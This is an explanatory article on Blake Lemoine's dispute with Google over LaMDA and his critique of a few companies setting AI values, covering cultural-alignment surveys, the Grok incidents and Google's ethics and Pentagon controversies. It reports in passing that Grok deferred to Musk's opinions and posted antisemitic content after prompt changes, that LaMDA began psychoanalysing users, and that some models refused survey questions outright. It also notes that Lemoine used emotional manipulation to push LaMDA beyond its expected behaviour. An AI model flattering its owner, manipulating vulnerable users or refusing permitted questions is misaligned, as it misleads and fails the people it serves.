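# Blake Lemoine's critique of corporate control over AI and its values

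## Lemoine's dispute with Google and what he says it was about

Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, a software engineer from Louisiana, in July 2022. Six weeks earlier, the Washington Post had published his claim that LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), an AI system Google had not yet released, was sentient, meaning that it had feelings or experiences. Lemoine is best known for that claim, but he says his main complaint was that a small number of people inside a few companies decide, out of public view, how widely used AI systems behave and what values they express.

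### What LaMDA was

LaMDA was built around a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict and produce more text. Google then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further to steer it towards the answers the developer prefers. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, the developers collected conversations with the system and hired people to rate how sensible, specific, interesting and safe its responses were. They trained the model to rate its own responses in the same way, and the system replied with whichever response scored highest. In another round of training, the model learned to imitate the hired workers' searches so that it could consult an outside search system before answering.

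The ratings favoured talk that sounded like a person's. The essay *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* gives the example of a question about a favourite island. An answer naming Hawaii earned positive feedback because it was sensible and specific, even though LaMDA had never been to an island, while "I don't know" earned negative feedback. Google also built LaMDA to play roles. The writer Max Read points out that the company's own paper has LaMDA "acting as Mount Everest", and he suspects that Lemoine was talking to a role rather than to LaMDA itself.

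Lemoine makes a similar distinction himself. In Mind Matters News' *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?* (2024), he described LaMDA as a system that generates chatbots, and warned against confusing the chatbots' intelligence with that of the system behind them. The podcast was evidently recorded earlier, since the host speaks of LaMDA 2 as newly released. Lemoine also said LaMDA took in all of Google's AI, including the web index, the software that interprets YouTube videos and the route-finding in Google Maps, with a language model as the front end. The published account describes a language model and a search tool, and nothing on that scale. In a 2023 interview with Futurism, he said that the system that persuaded him was a more advanced one, connected to essentially every Google service, and that the public had still not had a chance to try it. Outsiders could not check this, which makes his claim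 about sentience harder to defend but lends some support to his complaint about secrecy.

### From bias testing to dismissal

Lemoine joined Google in 2015 with a master's degree in computer science and an unfinished doctorate on how language is learned. He told Futurism that he got into AI ethics through an internal project that looked for gender bias in the company's performance reviews. He had tested the LaMDA lab's software since 2016 and had shown its engineers how to add his own bias-reducing algorithm, but he was never on the team that built LaMDA.

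In 2021 Google was assessing whether LaMDA was safe enough to put into products. Bias was one of many concerns, and the safety team could not find anyone to test for it, so the vice president in charge asked Lemoine's manager. The testing became part of Lemoine's job for one quarter. He took LaMDA through conversations and exercises, noted the answers that troubled him and passed them to the developers, who could then retrain the system. Some of his questions were about religion, and these led him beyond what the job required. He told Michigan Public (2022) that he held follow-up conversations for his "own personal edification".

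One of the results was a long interview with LaMDA, dated March 2022, about whether it was sentient. In the introduction, Lemoine wrote that the system wanted above all to be "respected as a person" and that its argument at least deserved examination. He also wrote an internal report. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy* quotes the report's description of LaMDA as "possibly the most intelligent man-made artifact ever created", and its more careful remark that nobody could yet settle whether LaMDA was sentient. Google's executives looked at the material and dismissed it.

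On 6 June 2022 Google put him on paid leave. He told the Washington Post that the reason was a breach of confidentiality policy, and SiliconANGLE (2022) repeated this. The Post's story appeared on 11 June, and he made the interview public the same day. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, Lodewick (2022) writes that the leave followed the publication of the transcripts, but it came five days earlier. The more likely cause, reported by Bloomberg News (2022), is that he had shared confidential information about the project with third parties.

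Google did not change its position on sentience. A spokesperson said that today's conversational models "are not sentient" and that treating them as if they were human made no sense. The company dismissed Lemoine on 22 July. In *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2022) recounts that Lemoine broke the news himself a few hours later while recording a podcast with him.

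Lemoine kept commenting on the industry after he left Google. In March 2023 he compared Microsoft's new chatbot to a train wreck happening in real time (Bove, 2023, *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient says*). In the Futurism interview that year, he said he was leaning towards putting human-like AI "on the shelf" for about thirty years.

### Sentience or power

In August 2022 Lemoine told the Guardian that the press had fixed on sentience while he was trying to raise the concentration of power over AI. His earlier writing partly supports this. On the day his leave began, before any newspaper had covered his claims about sentience, he published a post titled "May be fired soon for doing AI ethics work". He attributed the leave to an investigation of "AI ethics concerns" he had been raising inside the company. Bloomberg Law's *Google Suspends AI Engineer Who Made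 Sentient Bot Claims* (2022) reports that he also drew a connection to Margaret Mitchell and other members of Google's AI ethics group whom the company had previously dismissed. So he saw the dispute as one over corporate conduct before his claims about sentience were publicly ridiculed.

He also quickly lost interest in the sentience debate. In *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine*, Guterl (2022) describes meeting him after he came back from his honeymoon in June and finding him dismissive of questions about sentience. Fortune (2022) reported that by the end of July he wanted people to know about LaMDA's prejudices and the narrow backgrounds of the engineers who, he said, could not see them. He was not concerned with convincing the public that LaMDA was sentient.

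Lemoine himself gave the press the sentience story. He titled the interview "Is LaMDA Sentient?" and told the Post, "I know a person when I talk to it". Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* repeated his statement to Wired that he "legitimately" believed LaMDA was a person. When he released the transcript, he wrote in a post that Dazed reproduced that Google might call this sharing proprietary property, but he called it sharing a conversation with one of his coworkers. He also introduced LaMDA to a lawyer and then insisted that LaMDA, not he, had retained the lawyer. These statements gave reporters in June 2022 good reason to lead with sentience rather than the concentration of corporate power.

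The two accounts are compatible as Lemoine's beliefs, but less consistent about which concern he put first. His post of 6 June shows a dispute about ethics, including how Google treated LaMDA. He emphasized the sharper charge, that a few people hold power over everyone else's AI, only in the weeks after.

Asked in the podcast conversation why he released a confidential document, Lemoine answered that once people begin to create intelligent entities, the decision is no longer a private one. Deciding what kinds of entities to create, and how to fit them into society, was "not something that Google should have the monopoly power to do". Here his argument about power appears to depend on his argument about minds, since the public gets a say because the thing is an intelligent entity. But in the same conversation he also gave the reason that the technology would have a dramatic effect on society.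 That reason is enough by itself to justify a public say, whether or not the technology is conscious.

### Which claims need a sentient machine

Some of what Lemoine asked for makes sense only if LaMDA had an inner life. He wanted Google to seek LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and he complained to Dazed that only "a handful of people at Google" considered consent relevant. Prindle Institute (2022) separates three suppositions in his position: that LaMDA understands its own responses, that it is sentient, and that it is a person. If LaMDA can feel pleasure and pain, what people do to it matters morally, but it has the kind of rights and responsibilities Lemoine had in mind only if it is a person.

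Consent also requires more than sentience, since a dog can suffer but cannot agree to take part in a study. Lemoine later told Futurism that the best model for living with such systems was the relationship between people and their dogs, in which the owner has duties. He still believed that the systems could suffer and feel joy. But the comparison gives them a much lower status than that of a coworker with legal representation, and it gives up most of the claim that LaMDA was not Google's property.

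The evidence for these claims was thin, and Lemoine did not claim it was scientific. "There is no scientific framework in which to make those determinations," he wrote, adding that his views on LaMDA's personhood rested on his religious beliefs. The transcript did not supply the missing evidence. In one passage, which Vice reprinted, he told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA replied, "Absolutely." Google had trained LaMDA to give sensible and specific replies to whatever premise a user supplied, so it would very probably have produced that answer with or without an inner life. Lemoine told the podcast's host that he did not expect to convince anyone who ruled out machine sentience from the start.

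Lemoine's other claims do not depend on whether LaMDA was sentient. He said that it had absorbed biased views of religions and ethnic groups, and that the people correcting it were too alike to notice. His complaint about secrecy does not depend on sentience either. As he described it to Futurism, a company builds a system in private, prepares its public relations and consults its lawyers. It may then lobby for favourable rules before anyone outside knows that the technology exists, so regulators negotiate rules whose effects they cannot foresee. He drew an example from his own experience, saying that Google had possessed something close to Bard, the chatbot it released in 2023, for more than two years. This supports his claim about the delay but does not show that Google used the time to lobby. In the same interview, he said that the company had spent those two years on safety work and was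 acting in what it believed to be a responsible manner.

One of Lemoine's questions is whether companies should build systems that express emotions and draw people into emotional relationships at all. The question does not depend on whether the systems are sentient. He notes that some scientists who are sure such systems feel nothing still oppose building them, because they think the imitation of feeling harms the people who interact with them.

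### The charge of distraction

Some of Lemoine's critics shared his suspicion of the big technology companies. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google AI researcher, told Vice in June 2022 that the discussion "feels like a well-calibrated distraction". She complained that critics had to spend their time "refuting childsplay nonsense" while the companies that profit from the mystique of AI took control of decision making and core infrastructure. On this view, Lemoine was not only mistaken but also drawing attention away from the corporate control he said he cared about.

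Malik (2022) argued along the same lines in *Fantasy Fears and Real Issues*, a column for the Observer, writing that there was plenty to worry about in AI but that none of it had to do with sentience. Facial recognition had led to arrests based on mistaken data, software in hospitals and recruitment could repeat the prejudices of the society it learned from, and police had obtained recordings from home speakers. Malik thought nobody needed LaMDA's consent to experiment on it, but that people needed corporations and governments to be more open about how they were using AI for surveillance and control. Lemoine could have agreed with most of this, apart from the point about consent.

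When Futurism asked Lemoine whether sentience might be a distraction, he said he did not like "playing those word games" and that people could use whatever vocabulary they preferred. His concern was that too little work went into transparency and into understanding how the models reach their answers. He also complained that endless argument over whether the systems think was holding up research into how they think.

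Lemoine also described a specific safety problem. Google had trained LaMDA to help users with their needs, and he said that in his tests the system came to treat mental health as the most important need and began to psychoanalyse people. He says he warned Google about this. By the time of the interview, a Belgian man had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot, and Lemoine called such a death predictable. The danger he describes arises when a chatbot trained on a vague goal talks to a vulnerable person. Only his word supports the account of what LaMDA did, but his reasoning about public safety holds even if he is entirely wrong about sentience.

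That answers one argument for dismissing Lemoine, but not Whittaker's, which was about attention and not about whether his other concerns were false. Lemoine's sentience claim hurt him there. Kahn (2022) opened *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* by observing that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Lemoine was a valuable witness because he knew first-hand how Google tested an unreleased system, but he lost credibility by making the claim he was least able to support.

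It is harder to say whether this hurt the wider public debate. Malik's column on bias and surveillance began with the LaMDA story, and Kahn's article moved from the ridicule to what it called big problems in the field. Some readers presumably first learned of those problems because of Lemoine. "Well-calibrated" is also a poor description of a story that Google denied from the first day, although Vice pointed out that a Google vice president had written in the Economist only a week earlier that AI models were making strides towards something like human consciousness.

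The "childsplay" part of the objection now looks weakest. *Блейка Лемуан попереджав людство, що ШІ може бути свідомим* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Washington Post reporting, quotes the Cambridge academic Lucius Caviola as saying that everyone thought Lemoine was crazy four years ago, and that several researchers at Google itself now work directly on whether AI could be conscious. Anthropic also studies the question openly, and at least 46 organisations work in the field, according to a guide that Caviola helped to compile. Neuroscientists remain generally sceptical that current models are conscious, so these developments don't vindicate Lemoine's claims about LaMDA. But companies that build and sell AI now conduct part of the research into machine minds, an arrangement he was objecting to in 2022.

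## Lemoine's argument that AI spreads the values of a few companies

In Business Insider's *An engineer who was fired by Google says its AI chatbot is 'pretty racist'* (2022), Lemoine said that "a dozen people behind closed doors" were deciding what LaMDA should believe about religion and politics. He never set out the argument behind this complaint formally, but his interviews contain most of it:

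1. People will increasingly learn about the world, including religion, politics and rights, by asking AI systems.
2. What a system says on these subjects comes from its training data and from the rules its developer sets.
3. Both come from a narrow group of people.
4. So people from other cultures must adapt to that group's outlook or go unrepresented.

Lemoine told Business Insider that large amounts of data from many communities and cultures were missing. He said developers had a moral duty to collect what was not on the internet, or they would build an AI "biased towards rich, white Western values". As for the rules, he said the engineers had never been poor or lived in a developing country, so they could not see how the system might affect people unlike themselves. He had made a similar case to Bloomberg Technology in June 2022. According to The Edge Media's *LaMDA* (2022), a commentary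 by the media scholar Heidi Rae Cooley, he asked what responsibility developers had to involve the public in deciding which intelligent machines to create.

This charge is often called "AI colonialism". *AI colonialism*, a commentary in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Business Standard, borrowed the phrase from the journalist Karen Hao and applied it to the LaMDA story. Lemoine did not use the phrase with Business Insider, and Cooley does not attribute it to him.

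### How values get into a model

In Mind Matters' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023), Lemoine said that everything an AI system does comes from either its programming or its training data. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), Google's own account of the system, shows how values entered it through both.

LaMDA was trained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text, more than 90% of it in English. A model learns the associations in such text along with the grammar. Lemoine's example was religion. Christianity's share of web text is far larger than its share of the world's believers, so a model asked to guess someone's religion may rely on how often each religion appears on the web rather than on where the person lives. Cooley objects that the public wrote this text and so shares responsibility for the model's output ("We are LaMDA"), though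 she accepts that the source material does not represent everyone equally.

The second route was fine-tuning. Google drew up a list of safety objectives based on its published AI principles, including one against unfair bias. Paid workers then held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, sometimes trying to make it break the rules. Three other workers checked each reply against the objectives. A reply counted as safe if, for each objective, at least two of them found no violation. Google trained LaMDA to predict these judgments, along with the ratings of quality, and LaMDA then discarded any reply it predicted would fail. Google also used the predictions to filter 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue down to 800,000, and trained LaMDA again on those.

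All the hand-labelled material came to less than 0.001% of the original training data, yet it changed the system's behaviour substantially. Whoever writes the list of objectives therefore has far more influence over the result than any ordinary contributor to the web.

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their objectives were "developed for a U.S. societal context" and "cannot be treated as universal". They also report that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the workers, and that they did not study how the workers disagreed. Under a two-out-of-three vote, a worker who alone recognised an insult to their own culture would have been outvoted. The paper recommends involving the affected communities before anyone offers LaMDA to a global public.

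Google's researchers had thus conceded much of Lemoine's third step in January 2022, five months before he went public. The public could read a description of the safety objectives in an appendix but had no part in choosing them.

### What Lemoine's own tests can show

In his most careful test, Lemoine asked LaMDA to continue a story in which a man applies for a bank loan, and kept the result as a baseline. Then he changed one detail, making the man old instead of young, or Chinese instead of white, and looked for differences in what happened at the bank. Because only one detail changes, any consistent difference must come from the model's treatment of that detail. He explained this design to Mind Matters but gave no results.

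He also asked LaMDA to play a religious officiant in various places and name its religion. By his account, it did quite well. He then asked about Israel as a trick question, because any single answer would show bias. LaMDA said it belonged to "the one true religion, the Jedi Order".

The replies Lemoine publicised came from cruder prompts. LaMDA suggested going for fried chicken and waffles when asked for an impression of a Black man from Georgia, and answered that "Muslims are more violent than Christians" when asked about different religious groups. Lemoine gave documents about the religious bias to a US senator, Business Insider reports.

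Replies like these prove that LaMDA could produce such statements despite Google's filters, but not how often it did so, and its answers varied from one attempt to the next. Asking for an impression also encourages a stereotype, so the useful comparison would have been an impression of a white man from Georgia. The developers could still correct what Lemoine found before any release.

The examples also fit his argument less well than he thought. Google had written a rule against unfair bias, and the remark about Muslims broke it. That is evidence that Google had too little control over what its model had learned from the web, which is nearly the opposite of imposing its own values. Almost any American engineer would have spotted the problem in both examples. To support his claim that the engineers were blind to such problems, he needed an insult that nobody in a Californian office would recognise.

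### What surveys of many countries show

Researchers have since tested the claim on a much larger scale by giving models questions from opinion polls. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, took 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which polls more than a thousand people in each of 66 countries and regions. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, to assign a percentage to each possible answer.

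They then scored how closely those percentages matched the real ones in each country. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the model put all its weight at one end of the scale while everyone in the country chose the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. On a question with four possible answers, these scores would put the model about a third of a step from Americans and two thirds of a step from Egyptians.

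No model can match every country, because countries disagree with one another. Liu and colleagues therefore used the average of all the human answers as a baseline. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as that average did, and matched some developed countries better. It matched most countries worse than the average did, especially developing ones. This supports Lemoine's third step, though not perfectly, because Slovakia and Mongolia also scored surprisingly high, which the quantity of text online cannot explain.

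Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used only ten questions but compared twelve models with 88 countries. They placed the models on a well-known map of the world's cultures. One axis runs from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. Two models could not be placed because too many of their responses were refusals. The other ten were all in the self-expression half, along with the English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

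These results show no common slant on religion, however, which was the subject Lemoine worried about most. Four of the ten models fell on the traditional side of the religious axis and six on the secular side. Two models from the same company, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were almost two units apart.

Such measurements can shift with the wording and format of the questions. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated their questions in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. The change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, rerunning and rewording the prompt together produced more variation than there was between models. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports a similar problem with question format. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's label instead of its text,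 often shifted the answers by more than the real differences between human cultures.

These problems rule out precise rankings, such as a claim that one company's model is more American than another's, but they weaken the general finding less. The friendly and combative tones pushed the average model further towards self-expression, so a fairer choice of tone would not obviously remove the lean. However, the surveys measure only what models answer, while Lemoine's fourth step is about how those answers affect readers, and a model with a Western outlook could leave its users' beliefs unchanged.

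### Steering and Chinese models

Users can also change the outlook they get. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of moving a model towards a particular country's outlook. The scores for China were as follows.

| How they asked | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 0.817 | 0.835 |
| In Chinese | 0.850 | 0.860 |
| In English, telling the model to answer as someone from China | 0.863 | 0.895 |
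| In Chinese, with the same instruction | 0.883 | 0.898 |
| In Chinese, with the instruction and five real survey results | 0.898 | 0.904 |

With the most help, DeepSeek-R1 matched Chinese opinion as well as it matched American opinion with no help. So the models have learned a good deal about how other people think, and their Western lean is largely a default.

Defaults still matter, because most people never change them and users will only correct a slant they have noticed. Someone who writes in Chinese gets part of the correction automatically, but a Kenyan who writes in English does not. Telling the model which nationality to adopt produced the larger gains, but hardly anyone does that before asking for advice about a marriage or an election.

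The table is also relevant to a second objection, that China's success in AI has ended whatever control Silicon Valley had. Without steering, DeepSeek-R1 was no closer to Chinese opinion than GPT-5 was. On Nguyen and Ahmad's map, two small Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-6B, were close to GPT-4o. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers train on much of the same text as American developers do. If so, Lemoine was right about the data, but ownership by a few American companies does not cause the lean.

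Ownership matters more for the rules on what models may say. Chinese regulations require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so developers there restrict what their models say about politics. Competition from China therefore adds a second group of rule-makers, which answers to a government.

Open-weight models are a better reply to Lemoine, since anyone can download and retrain them, and a university or ministry can adapt one to its own culture. The results so far are modest. One of the two models that Nguyen and Ahmad could not place was AceGPT, built for Arabic speakers, which declined to answer a question about national pride. They also cite earlier work in which models made for Arabic defaulted to Western cultural assumptions even when prompted in Arabic.

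### Who writes the rules now

Lemoine's "dozen people" are easier to identify than they were in 2022, because some developers now publish guidelines for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 names the philosopher Amanda Askell as its primary author and credits a few colleagues with other large parts, so Lemoine's number was about right, at least for Anthropic. OpenAI writes a similar document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026. The process is now less hidden than Lemoine's phrase "closed doors" suggests, because anyone can read the rules and complain about them, but the companies still decide what the rules are.

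Lemoine was asking for a wider group of people to choose an AI's values. An obvious defence of the companies is that somebody has to choose them, but this only answers a demand for an AI without values. A model that is asked about abortion must take some approach to the question, and declining to answer is one approach. Meta's Llama 3.1 refused Nguyen and Ahmad's questions on abortion and homosexuality in every wording. Thoppilan and colleagues made the same point about LaMDA, writing that no single set of objectives could accommodate cultures whose norms conflict.

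Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much and how quickly one company can change what its chatbot says. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to instructions encouraging Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people. That same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI said the model was trying to align itself with the company, and changed the instructions.

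A few sentences of instructions were enough to cause the first two episodes without retraining Grok, and they took effect for every user at once. These episodes illustrate Lemoine's worry more clearly than anything in the LaMDA paper. Grok's users caught each change within days because the results were so strange, but a small, steady slant in its answers about tax or divorce would be much harder to notice.

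### Is it colonialism?

Karen Hao uses the term "AI colonialism" to mean something more material than Lemoine did. ThinkND's introduction to one of her talks describes an industry that extracts people's data and exploits their labour to enrich the wealthy at the expense of the poor. The Business Standard recounts one of her examples, a network of security cameras in wealthy, mostly white suburbs of South Africa, where facial recognition errors mainly affect Black people. It also cites the researcher Phil Jones on the poorly paid workers, many in the global South, who label data for technology companies.

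The two complaints can even conflict. Hao objects that companies take too much from poor countries and pay too little for it, while Lemoine objected that they had collected too little data from those countries to represent them. If Google had followed his advice and sent people to gather the missing data, it could easily have added to the extraction Hao describes, unless the communities had agreed and shared in the proceeds.

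Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, comes much closer to Lemoine's meaning in *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023). Colonial powers changed the beliefs and values of the people they ruled, and Varshney argues that developers repeat this when they fine-tune models on one morality as though it applied everywhere. As an alternative, he draws on the Hindu idea of *viśeṣa-dharma*, that right and wrong depend partly on a person's circumstances. He wants open models that different communities can adapt, and developers who include traditions of knowledge they now leave out.

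In this sense the word describes a real imbalance, because people in Egypt or Myanmar use systems that fit American opinion better than their own and have almost no say in the rules. It fits less well in that colonial governments ruled by force, whereas an Egyptian who dislikes an American chatbot can ignore it, switch to a Chinese one or retrain an open one. That freedom would mean much less if schools, employers or government offices came to rely on a single system.

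## Lemoine's charges about Google's handling of AI ethics, and the replies

A few people's control over an AI's values would matter less if their company listened to objections from its own staff, but Lemoine said Google did not. He accused it of giving its ethics staff no power over products, judging his claims with a closed mind, discriminating based on religion and pushing out employees who objected.

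### The "fig leaf"

In July 2022, after Google dismissed him, Lemoine told Business Insider that Google's engineers were building bigger systems to increase revenue "with no mindset towards ethics". He called AI ethics "a fig leaf" that let Google say it had tried but had to make its quarterly earnings.

Lemoine's account in June had been more precise and kinder to Google. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022), published the day after his leave began, he said that product teams did not need an ethics review from his division, Responsible AI. The division had to persuade them that ethics would make the product better. If it failed, he said, "it's not like they stop making the product". A few teams that heard from customers when things went wrong, such as YouTube, did ask for reviews. Overall, he thought Google was "heading in the right direction".

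The June version of the charge is stronger because it describes how the company worked and a former colleague supported it. Dylan Baker, an engineer who had left Google's ethical AI team that February, told Tech Brew that teams had little incentive to change anything for ethical reasons. Alex Hanna, who left at the same time, said Google had not kept its promise to double its ethics research staff to 200. Google declined to give figures. Marian Croak, who ran the division, said its teams were growing. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product, said merging the teams had improved their links with the rest of the company, but neither she nor Croak claimed that the division could stop a product.

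Google replied to the "fig leaf" remark by telling Business Insider that LaMDA had been through 11 rounds of ethical review, that a research paper described its responsible development, and that Google was holding the system back although other organisations had released similar ones. Google did not say in its reply who carried out the reviews, what they found or whether any of them could have ended the project.

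Lemoine's account supports part of this defence. He was able to report the biases he found to LaMDA's developers. In TechTarget's *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI*, he said that Google was being very careful about the pace of development and that his data had made it "pump the brakes even more". An ethics process that existed only for show would not have slowed development. But Google released Bard in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and competition very likely influenced the timing.

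### The official who said "Nothing"

In April 2022 Lemoine sent senior executives a document arguing that LaMDA was sentient. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into his claims and dismissed them, according to Tiku's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022), the Washington Post story that made him famous.

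Lemoine told TechTarget that he asked the head of Responsible Innovation what evidence would convince her, and that she answered, "Nothing. Programs can't be sentient." His account is the only evidence of this exchange. He had complained of the same attitude in a post of 11 June, writing that Google was basing its LaMDA policy on the "faith-based beliefs" of a few executives. AI and Faith's *Has Google’s LaMDA Created a Sentient AI?* summarises the post.

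Google's spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, described the review differently. He told Tiku that a team including ethicists and technologists had examined the claims under the company's AI Principles and found no evidence for sentience "and lots of evidence against it". Someone who believes that no program could be sentient would not need to weigh evidence, so either Lemoine misreported the conversation or not everyone at Google shared Gennai's view. The second is quite possible. Agüera y Arcas had just written in the Economist that, while talking to LaMDA, "I felt the ground shift under my feet", though he still rejected Lemoine's conclusion.

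Lemoine also weakened this complaint by holding that no scientific framework existed for deciding whether LaMDA was sentient. If none existed, he could hardly blame an official for failing to name the evidence that would settle the question.

More practically, Lemoine asked Google to study LaMDA with the methods of psychology as well as its standard tests. He said that in one experiment he had used emotional manipulation to get LaMDA to do things its developers had not believed possible. That would be a useful safety finding about any chatbot, and Google could have followed it up without taking a position on sentience. Lemoine thought the company avoided psychological tests because they would imply that LaMDA had something like a mind. But he told TechTarget that he had never been in the executive meetings and did not know the executives' reasons.

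Some of Google's public replies were no better. Gabriel said that Lemoine was a software engineer, not an ethicist, but Google had placed him in Responsible AI and asked him to test LaMDA for bias. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told Tiku that she used to introduce newcomers to Lemoine, calling him "Google's conscience". The two sides also contradicted each other on a point that nobody outside Google could check. Lemoine said Google was testing two LaMDA models, Cat and Dino, for talking to children, and Gabriel said it was testing no part of LaMDA for that.

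### Religious discrimination

Lemoine made this charge about his workplace before he made it about LaMDA. On 2 June 2022 he published the post "Religious Discrimination at Google", in which, according to AI and Faith, he described his experience as a Christian from the American South and compared it to a Hindu colleague's caste discrimination complaint, which he had supported. He was "certain" that devout employees of every religion could tell similar stories. This may be true, but his own experience and a prediction about his colleagues do not establish it.

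He then extended the charge to the executives who would not accept that LaMDA had a soul. Tiku reports that Lemoine had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person. This part of the charge fails, because an employer does not discriminate against an employee by declining to base its laboratory's decisions on his religious conclusion.

Lemoine's third target was LaMDA's remarks about religious groups. According to a New York Times report quoted by SFist (2022), he claimed that documents he gave to a US senator's office were evidence that "Google and its technology engaged in religious discrimination". He also spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee. Outsiders have only his description of the documents. Business Insider reports that he handed them over before his leave, so the breach of confidentiality that Google cited may have included a disclosure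 to Congress. That would be more serious than a leak to a newspaper, because Congress is one of the few bodies with the power to investigate a company like Google.

### Gebru and Mitchell

Mitchell, whose dismissal Lemoine likened to his own treatment, had led the Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru. In 2020 the two, with the linguist Emily Bender and others, wrote a paper warning that large language models absorb prejudice from the internet and that people would perceive a mind behind the text.

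In WIRED, Simonite (2021) describes a video meeting in which a Google executive ordered Gebru to retract the paper or take her name off it. Google forced her out on 2 December 2020, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), and within two weeks more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition in protest. Google said that she had set conditions for staying and that it had accepted her resignation. In *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, Kahn (2021) reports that the company fired Mitchell the following February and said she had moved confidential files out of the company. Gebru and Mitchell (2022) say in *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient* that they lost their jobs because Google disliked the paper.

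Google's stated reason for dismissing Mitchell closely resembles the one it later gave for dismissing Lemoine, who it said had persistently violated "clear employment and data security policies" despite "lengthy engagement" with him. Gebru's case fits Lemoine's charge best, because she was doing the work Google had hired her to do and the dispute was over publishing criticism of a technology central to its business. Lemoine's own case is the weakest example, since many employers would have dismissed him for publishing an internal transcript and bringing in a lawyer for the product, whatever they thought of his ethics.

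Three such departures in 20 months show that prominent critics did badly at Google, but the cases differ too much to show that Google had a policy of removing critics. Critics who were not fired could also feel pressure. Hanna told Tech Brew that after Gebru and Mitchell left, approval for research papers remained "arduous" and depended heavily on which reviewer a paper got.

Mitchell admired Lemoine but thought he was wrong about LaMDA. When she read a shortened version of his document, she saw a computer program, not a person. She and Gebru argued that calling a product sentient shifts the blame for any harm from the company that made it to "an independent being". This is a serious problem for Lemoine, because his complaint about bias depends on Google being responsible for LaMDA's remark about Muslims, but if LaMDA is a person with opinions, the remark is its own opinion. His later comparison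 of AI systems to dogs avoids this problem, since an owner is responsible for what a dog does.

### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon contract

A change Google made to its AI principles after Lemoine left is a better test of the "fig leaf" charge. The principles, published in 2018, listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google removed both prohibitions on 4 February 2025.

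All Tech Is Human's *A Vanishing Act* accuses Google of erasing its principles. This overstates the change, since Google published a revised set that still mentions human oversight and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement as chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, later told an interviewer, "Nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The 2018 principles did contain such a test, but they also ruled out some uses regardless of its result, and Google dropped those prohibitions.

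In 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, describes organising a petition that about 250 colleagues signed and writing a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis sent Turner to two senior policy staff, who passed the proposal to their juniors and never gave a verdict on it. Turner also signed a letter with more than 600 other employees asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified AI work.

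Google signed in late April. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Turner left on 9 June. The essay warns readers that they cannot verify its account of private conversations, but the contract terms come from press reports.

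Others left too. René Mayrhofer, a senior Android security engineer, resigned that month. According to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*, he recalled a time when Google cancelled Pentagon work because its staff objected. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned in October over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries. She told the BBC that people at Google feared retaliation, according to the Chinese outlet Guancha (2026).

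Google replied in the same BBC report that it reviews all its public-sector contracts by a consistent process that includes its AI Principles, that employees have safe channels for raising concerns, and that it forbids retaliation. An ethics review apparently did stop one project. Turner acknowledges that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Google kept quiet about the review and officially gave a lack of "resourcing" as its reason.

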